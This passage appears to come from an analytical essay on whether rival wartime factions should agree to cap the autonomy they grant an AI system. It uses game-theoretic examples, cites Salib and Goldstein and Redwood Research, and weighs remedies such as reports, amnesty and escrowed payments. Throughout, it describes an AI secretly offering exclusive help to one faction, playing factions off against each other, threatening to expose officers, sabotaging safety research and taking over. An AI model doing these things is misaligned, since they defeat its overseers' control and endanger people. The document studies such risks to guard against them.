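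Suppose a general thinks he has a 20 per cent chance of surviving the month under the cap and a 50 per cent chance with the system's full help. If he cares only about his own survival and puts the takeover risk at 30 per cent, deterring him requires a 71 per cent chance that somebody will detect the concession and cancel its benefit. Under the same cap, a 29 per cent chance might be enough to deter his government.

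Subgroups also make the problem more like the one with many customers. Spier and Che, in *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement*, study a defendant who faces several lawsuits and makes a separate offer to each plaintiff. The plaintiffs settle for less than the combined value of their claims. They do worse when there are more of them, when the offers come one after another, and when the plaintiffs make the offers themselves. An army whose commanders could each propose terms to an AI system would have all three problems.

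A faction can at least protect itself by requiring several officers to sign any concession. Suppose the system has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each of five officers, and they decide independently. Its chance of getting a concession is about 67 per cent if one signature is enough, but about 1 in 3,000 if all five must sign. In practice the protection would be weaker, because the same defeat would frighten all the officers and their decisions would not be independent. Requiring unanimity would also slow the faction down when it needed to match an enemy's concession.

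### The argument, premise by premise

The case for thinking that an AI system could break a cap can be put as follows.

Premise 1: The system can approach one faction, or part of one, without the other faction knowing.

Premise 2: Its exclusive help would greatly raise that faction's chance of victory.

Premise 3: The faction believes that the system will deliver this help.

Premise 4: The faction fears that its rival will accept if it does not.

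Premise 5: The rival cannot respond in time.

Conclusion: At least one faction will break the cap.

The argument does not always need the fourth premise. At a takeover risk of 30 per cent, an undetected defection benefits even a faction that trusts its rival completely. At 40 per cent, both sides would rather keep the agreement, so the AI system has to make one side fear that the other will defect, or make it a better offer.

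The system could contact one faction privately (premise 1) even though each faction runs it on its own machines and can read its logs, because the enemy, which would need to detect the contact, can't see those logs. Privacy is harder to secure when the system approaches a subgroup, since a government can read what the system tells its generals. But the government would still have to check the logs, and a general may control the people who would do the checking.

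The second premise is doubtful if several AI systems are about equally capable. A faction that could get similar help from another system under the cap would have little reason to concede more autonomy to any one of them. In the running example, a lone defection is worthwhile only if the system's help raises the chance of victory to at least about 71 per cent. Competition between systems could easily reduce the value of any one system's help below that threshold.

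On the other hand, having more systems means more offers to the factions, and a system that expects a better one to replace it next year has a reason to make a generous offer now. Several systems might also ally with one another. If A and B each conceded to a different system, the combined takeover risk could be higher than if one system served both. Competition protects the cap best when the systems are close in ability and the factions can easily switch between them.

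The third premise seems the weakest. A system that already serves both sides would struggle to promise exclusive help credibly, as its dealings with B after A's concession would show. Autonomy is also an unusual thing to offer in exchange for help, because it is hard to take back. A faction that offers money can pay in instalments and stop if the help doesn't arrive. But a system that has had a month of freedom may have gained resources and influence that it keeps after the faction withdraws its permission. The faction has to grant the autonomy before it receives the help, and no court can make the system keep its side of the deal.

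A faction would need to trust the system to keep its promise. Suppose that if the system broke that promise, the faction would have the same chances in the war as under the cap but would still bear the 30 per cent takeover risk. An evenly matched faction that was sure of escaping detection would then accept only if it thought the system at least 71 per cent likely to deliver. For the losing faction, the figure is 43 per cent. The system might earn that trust by first giving a sample of its help, such as one decoded enemy order. It would also have a reason to keep its word for a while if it wanted further concessions later. Neither the sample nor that incentive would prove that it would keep helping once it had everything it wanted.

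One objection to the fourth premise is that enemies may understand each other better than either understands the AI system. After a year of war, A's generals know a good deal about how B's generals think, and each side knows the other wants to survive. Neither side has comparable experience with the AI system. Powerful rivals have often exploited a weaker party that tried to play them off against each other, because the rivals talked to each other more often than the weaker party could talk to either. For example, if a pre-industrial tribe offered to help one colonial power trap another, the two powers might already have compared the offers it made to each.

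In a war, though, the AI system probably has the advantage in communication, since it works with both staffs all day while the factions may exchange a message once a month. The colonial comparison is also not very reassuring, because colonial powers often fought one another with local allies on each side. And understanding B could make A more afraid, if A learns that B is desperate enough to accept. The objection is a good reason for the factions to talk to each other, but it does not show that they will.

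The last premise depends on how quickly the system's help takes effect. Even excellent plans take time to carry out, because troops and ammunition have to be moved. If the enemy's fighting visibly improved within a week and the war wasn't decided for another three months, B would have time to match the concession. But the help could be a single decisive operation, and B might attribute the first signs to a new general or better weather. B could also notice in time and still not match the concession, if it believed that a second one would make a takeover almost certain.

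### Telling the enemy about every approach

The factions could agree to report every offer an AI system makes to either of them. A laboratory study by Landeo and Spier, also called *Naked Exclusion*, supports the general idea. It tested exclusive contracts of the kind that Rasmusen and colleagues describe. When the seller had to offer all buyers the same terms, the situation resembled a stag hunt. Letting the buyers talk to each other first made the contracts less effective, even though nothing they said was binding. The result applies most directly to a war in which both factions would rather keep the cap. If a faction would gain by defecting alone, talking does not by itself remove the temptation.

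Reports would still be useful in that case, because the factions could compare them. If the system had promised exclusive help to both, each would learn that the promise was worthless and might no longer trust the system enough for accepting to make sense. If it had told each that the other was about to concede, they could discover that too. The factions would have to exchange these reports through people and machines that the system could not influence.

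A faction that meant to accept an offer would not report it, so silence would be hard to interpret. If A had reported twelve approaches and B none, A might conclude that B was hiding something. But the system could have approached only A, perhaps to make B look guilty. Reports can also give away military secrets. A report that the system had approached the commander of a bridgehead would suggest that he was in trouble. The factions would therefore have to leave out names and places, at least until the information was old.

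### Matching clauses and equal terms

A matching clause would commit each faction in advance to grant any concession it catches the other granting. This would make the threat of retaliation more believable, especially if a faction might otherwise hesitate to retaliate for fear of adding to the takeover risk, but it would not make detection more likely.

The clause also has a serious drawback, which is that it would reward an AI system for causing the first breach. A system that persuaded one faction would get a concession from the other as well. A false alarm could also trigger the clause. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance over the course of the war that one side wrongly concludes that the other has defected and matches a concession that never happened. Keeping the cap is then worth 0.455 to each faction, exactly what it could expect from cheating with a 50 per cent chance of detection.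 The factions would need a short delay for questions before the clause took effect, but a faction that really had cheated would use the delay to its advantage.

The factions could instead penalize the AI system. If they confirmed that it had offered one of them something in exchange for a concession, both would reduce its permissions by the same amount for a month. A system that valued its existing freedom would then risk losing some of it by making such an offer. But both factions would also lose some of the system's help, and the one that relied on it more would be reluctant to report an offer.

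Segal's finding about equal terms suggests another rule, that neither faction may accept help from the system unless the other can have it on the same terms. If both kept to this rule, accepting an offer would leave each with 0.35 instead of 0.56, so neither would have a reason to accept. The AI system is not a party to the agreement, so the factions would have to enforce the rule on themselves. A secret exclusive deal would break it, just as it would break the cap. The rule would be most useful for open offers, such as the slightly better one that tempted A at a takeover risk of 40 per cent.

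### Amnesty for a faction that confesses

Competition authorities often grant amnesty to the first cartel member to confess, in order to break up the cartel. Two factions could instead use amnesty to save their agreement after a breach. If one faction admitted a concession to the AI and withdrew it within a fixed time, the other would not make a matching concession.

Suppose A has secretly conceded and then discovers that the takeover risk is 40 per cent, not 30. If B has a 29 per cent chance of detecting the breach, staying silent is worth about 0.43 to A. Without an amnesty, confessing would lead B to match the concession and leave A with 0.30, so A stays silent. With an amnesty, A could return to the cap and its 50 per cent chance of victory, but only if it could take the autonomy back. If the takeover risk after withdrawal were still above about 14 per cent, A would do better to stay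 silent. An amnesty therefore works best in the first days after a breach, before the system can make itself hard to remove.

Individual officers may need an amnesty even more than governments do. A commander who has given an AI system a small unauthorised permission may face execution if he admits it. The system can then threaten to expose him, and each further concession makes confession more dangerous. An amnesty would let him report the first concession without punishment, while the damage was still small.

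A faction could abuse the amnesty by defecting, seeing whether the AI system's help wins the next battle, and confessing if it does not. The factions could limit this by allowing each side one confession and refusing amnesty to a side that the other has already accused. They could also require the confessing side to give up whatever it gained, though a captured town is much easier to return than knowledge of an enemy's codes.

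## Whether rivals should cap concessions at all

A cap could do harm even if both factions keep to it. If neither will offer an AI system anything, the system gains nothing by dealing openly and has more reason to act in secret. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) does not discuss wars between human factions, but it makes the more general argument that people and capable AI systems might attack each other when the systems have no lawful way to get what they want.

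### A system with nothing to lose

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. An owner who finds that the system has the wrong goals will have reason to switch it off or retrain it, and a system that can plan ahead will have reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side attacks or ignores the other. Humans attack by shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely, and the system attacks by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals.

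| | AI system attacks | AI system ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

A cap of zero, with nothing else on offer, could put an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with both factions at once, in which each side's best move is to attack. Threats of punishment do not help if the system already expects deletion, because they cannot make it worse off.

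A right not to be deleted may not be enough to change this. Suppose it lets humans exploit the system and get 3,500, while the system gets 1,500 for obeying. The system obeys, because rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to share, because the system needs more than 1,000 to obey and the humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. The right also reduces the humans' share, so the system has reason to doubt that they will respect it for long.

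Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more from peace than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

That result requires great patience, because at one exchange a day it would take more than four and a half years. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth even 0.1 per cent less than the one before, the total never passes 3,000, however many exchanges there are. Their figures are illustrative, and larger gains from trade would solve the problem. A war that might end the trade at any time makes it worse.

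Even when the two sides can trade, they might both attack, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The game is now a stag hunt. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side should trade unless it thinks the other is more than 83 per cent likely to attack.

Some evidence suggests that trade makes people more peaceful. In one experiment that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. It is much less certain that an AI system would respond the same way, especially if it expected to need people less each year.

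### Paying a weak system to confess

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a narrower bargain. Schemers are misaligned AI systems that hide their aims and plan how to evade their human supervisors. In the paper's opening story, an AI company has automated software engineering by March 2028. Its system secretly sabotages safety research but is too weak to take over. The company never finds out, and its next system, released that December, eventually takes over.

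A deal with the weaker system might have prevented this. The company would donate money to a foundation that represents the system's interests. In return, the system would stop its sabotage, show how it was misaligned, and report any security weaknesses it knew about. It could spend part of the money once the company had confirmed some of this. The rest would stay in escrow until the world was stable and there were better tools for checking whether the system had kept its word.

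Redwood Research expects such a system to have few good alternatives. By its definition, an early system has at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future, and more capable systems will soon replace it. Those successors may have different goals, and the early system cannot make an agreement with them because they do not exist yet. Redwood Research loosely compares a system that helps its successor to someone who betrays a besieged city hoping the conquering army will reward him, a strategy that has had mixed results.

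Two factions that banned every kind of deal with an AI system would lose this help, including information they need to enforce a cap. For example, the system might reveal secret signals that its copies use to cooperate, or admit that it has already approached an officer on the other side.

### Payments that leave oversight in place

Supporters of a cap can accept much of this argument, because an AI system may want things besides autonomy. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives a good reason to treat autonomy differently. Some bargains change the balance of power, so the side that gains can demand better terms later. His examples for AI systems are bargains over an off-switch and over whether a system may improve itself. Even a limited right to self-improvement shifts power towards the system.

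Of the payments in the published proposals, some would break a strict cap and others would not.

| Payment | Proposal | Effect on oversight during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to use as it wishes | Salib and Goldstein | Weakens it, unless humans approve and monitor the use |
| Freedom to make contracts | Salib and Goldstein | Weakens it, and could let the system trade with the enemy |
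| Money in a foundation, mostly for later use | Redwood Research | Little, while trustees hold the money |
| Keeping a copy of the system | Redwood Research | None, if the copy stays switched off |
| Asking how it wants its money spent | Redwood Research | Little, if humans can refuse |

Neither proposal completely rules out AI systems gaining power. Salib and Goldstein call political rights "probably superfluous" and would let the law punish AI systems for empowering themselves, but a rich system could legally buy considerable influence. Redwood Research forbids harmful spending but suggests a system's money might eventually pay for running many copies of it or for self-replicating spacecraft. Redwood also accepts that a powerful system might demand a substantial share of control over the future. Two factions would therefore need to limit both what they grant during the war and what they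 promise for afterward.

A cap on autonomy may even make other deals easier to keep. A 2025 forum post extends Salib and Goldstein's game by replacing humanity with an AI company or a government. The post is a draft, and its payoffs are its writer's guesses. While the system depends on the company for computing power and upkeep, its payoff is 1,500 for a successful attack and 4,000 if both sides leave each other alone. Once it can survive without the company, its payoff for a successful attack rises to 5,000, and attacking is its better choice no matter what the company does. A cap on autonomy would help keep the system dependent on the company.

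The post covers one human actor at a time, so it does not show what happens when two compete for the same system. Rivalry still affects its figures. The company gains only 2,000 by attacking its own system, partly because a competitor might then overtake it. An army would also hesitate to switch off its best system while the enemy kept one running. Its threat to switch the system off would be more believable if both sides had agreed to switch off their copies together.

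The same post suggests giving an AI system a limited political voice, perhaps 15 per cent of the seats in a legislature, but warns that the system could use those seats to weaken its overseers. Goldstein also considers giving AI systems citizenship, or a democratic state of their own, to make war with humanity less likely. Both would be hard to reconcile with a cap on concessions, because they give a system power that humans might not be able to take back.

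### Whether the system would believe a promise

Money held until after the war is safe for the factions but risky for the AI system, which has to help before it is paid. Redwood Research lists several reasons for the system to doubt the offer. People have often broken promises, and they may be more tempted to do so when several AI developers are competing. The system may also know that people train AI systems on invented facts, so the deal could be a lie.

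Redwood Research suggests setting money aside in advance, choosing trustees who care about their task, and paying immediately for anything the system can prove immediately. A very large promise may backfire because the system may find it too good to be true.

In a war, the system also has to consider whether the faction making the promise will survive. Suppose it values full control of the future at 100 and has a 5 per cent chance of getting it by acting covertly. If the attempt failed, it would receive no payment, so acting covertly is worth 5. Faction A promises it a payment worth 10 after the war if it behaves well. A has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the system thinks A would be 60 per cent likely to pay if it won. The promise is worth 3, so the system does better by acting covertly.

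If A and B jointly promise that whichever of them wins will give the system the 10, the promise is worth 6 and the system does better by behaving. A would have to promise about 17 to get the same result alone, and a losing faction with a 30 per cent chance of victory would have to promise about 28. Separate offers from A and B do not combine in the same way, because B will not reward a system that helped A to win. A joint promise also gives the system less reason to care which side wins.

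If A wins, it may see no reason to honour a promise it made jointly with a defeated enemy. To guard against this, the two factions could deposit the money with a neutral foundation before the system did anything for them. They would also have to agree on the amount and keep to it while the system could still try to split them.

Rivals that cap concessions might offer too little. Goldstein argues that people and AI systems are unusually likely to disagree about who would win a conflict between them, because AI abilities are hard to measure and no such war has happened. He also expects people to be overconfident. If the factions thought the system had a 1 per cent chance of success, they might jointly promise it 2 per cent. That promise would be worth 1.2 per cent to the system, which would reject it if it put its own chance at 5 per cent. The system could not easily prove its strength, because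 doing so would give the factions a reason to tighten their controls.

The rivals must also promise more as the system improves. If its chance of covert success grew from 5 to 30 per cent, their joint promise would have to grow from just over 8 to 50, half of what full control is worth to the system. Goldstein thinks AI could bring sudden power shifts of this kind, since new abilities sometimes appear without warning. A side that expects to lose power may attack first. He therefore proposes limiting how fast AI abilities grow, which a cap on autonomy would not do. But granting autonomy could cause a similarly sudden shift by making a covert attempt more likely to succeed. This is a strong reason to offer the system money instead, because each new freedom increases what the rivals must promise in return for its good behaviour.

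Factions A and B may find it easier to agree with each other than with the AI system. Matching an enemy's restraint works best when both sides have similar things to lose. Goldstein points out that an AI system may have no cities, civilians or prisoners, so a human army that spares such targets may get nothing comparable in return. A and B have all of these, and each can limit its own AI system to match the other's limits.

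Goldstein also revives a 1955 idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested publishing price lists for acts of war. In Goldstein's version, the list might name, for each human city, a group of computers that the AI system would lose if it attacked that city. Two factions could adapt this into a list of rewards, with a fixed sum for each security weakness the system reported. Paying small rewards promptly would give the system some evidence about whether the factions meant to pay larger ones.

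### Whether a cap wrongs the AI system

The moral objection applies however the AI system might respond. When baseball's owners stopped competing for one another's players, they wronged those players even though they still paid them. If an AI system has interests that count morally, two factions that rely on its work may also wrong it by agreeing to limit what it gets. The factions may also claim to be guarding against danger while acting partly out of contempt, as Britain and the Boers did when they agreed not to arm Africans.

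Nobody knows whether an AI system has such interests. Salib and Goldstein report that philosophers disagree about whether conscious experience is enough or the ability to feel pleasure or pain is also required, and that scientists have competing theories of how consciousness arises. They also argue that people rarely grant rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, as the treatment of farm animals shows. For both reasons, they prefer to argue for AI rights on grounds of human safety. They think the right to trade might also serve an AI system's welfare better than direct protections, because it lets the system choose what is good for it.

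A defender of the cap can reply that supervision is not in itself a wrong. Armies supervise their generals, and nobody has a right to command troops unsupervised. The baseball comparison applies better to an agreement that also limits the system's payment, its preservation and attention to its wishes. The factions could avoid most of that wrong by capping only autonomy and leaving themselves free to compete in harmless concessions. They might also let the system decline some kinds of work, though the cap would have to allow for the slight increase in autonomy.

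The reply is incomplete, because freedom may matter most to the system, and no sum of money would then make up for a lack of freedom. A cap would be more like a quarantine, which restricts people because they might be dangerous, even though they have done nothing wrong. Quarantines are easier to justify when they are temporary and subject to independent review. The factions could promise such a review after the war, though the victor would have to allow it.

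Even a faction that dismisses the moral argument has a reason to care how its enemy treats AI systems. Salib and Goldstein observe that a company that shuts down an AI system gets the benefit, while much of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone the system predicts would side with the company. If A threatened to delete a capable system, the system's response might also harm B. An agreement could therefore cover the treatment of AI systems as well as their autonomy.

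### When a cap favours the wrong side

A limit that applies equally to both sides can help one of them. In 1991 the United Nations banned arms sales to all of Yugoslavia. The Bosnian government, which had few heavy weapons, complained that the ban favoured Serb forces, who had taken over much of the Yugoslav army's equipment. If an aggressor is winning with tanks and artillery, a cap on concessions could take away the defender's best chance of recovery.

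The running example shows how bad the aggressor has to be before this outweighs the danger. Suppose the defender is the losing faction, with a 30 per cent chance of victory under the cap, and deserves to win. If it concedes autonomy to the AI system and the aggressor does not notice, it has a 42 per cent chance of victory, a 28 per cent chance of defeat and a 30 per cent chance of a takeover. On a scale where the defender's victory is worth 1 and a takeover 0, a neutral observer should want the defender to concede only if the aggressor's victory is worth less than about 0.29. If the aggressor has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and matching the concession, that threshold drops to about 0.05.

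People who expect to be exterminated may well think defeat is worth less than that, but people who expect a harsh peace probably should not. The calculation also never values a takeover below 0, although a takeover might harm neutral countries and later generations who have no say in the war. If a takeover is valued at −1, even an undetected concession is justified only when the aggressor's victory would also be well below 0.

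Under a cap, friendly countries could still help the defender by sending ammunition, money or more AI systems under the same supervision. The factions could not simply exempt the deserving side, because each would claim to be that side.

### Conditions that favour each view

Whether rivals should cap concessions depends mostly on how strong the AI system is. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but risk a good deal by trying. A weaker system has few covert options, so a strict cap is unlikely to provoke a successful rebellion, though it may still wrong the system and lose the help that Redwood Research hopes to buy. A much stronger system may need nothing from humans, in which case neither a cap nor a payment would restrain it.

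For systems in between, a cap is easier to defend if the factions can offer things that do not weaken oversight, and if a neutral party can hold what they offer. The case against a cap is stronger if the factions use it as an excuse to offer nothing, if nobody can make a promise that will outlast the war, or if one side faces extermination.

The factions may not know what the system wants, and asking it may not resolve this, because it has reason to bargain for more than it needs. They could test this by jointly offering it a small amount of money. If the system refused every offer except autonomy, the factions would have more reason to keep the cap.
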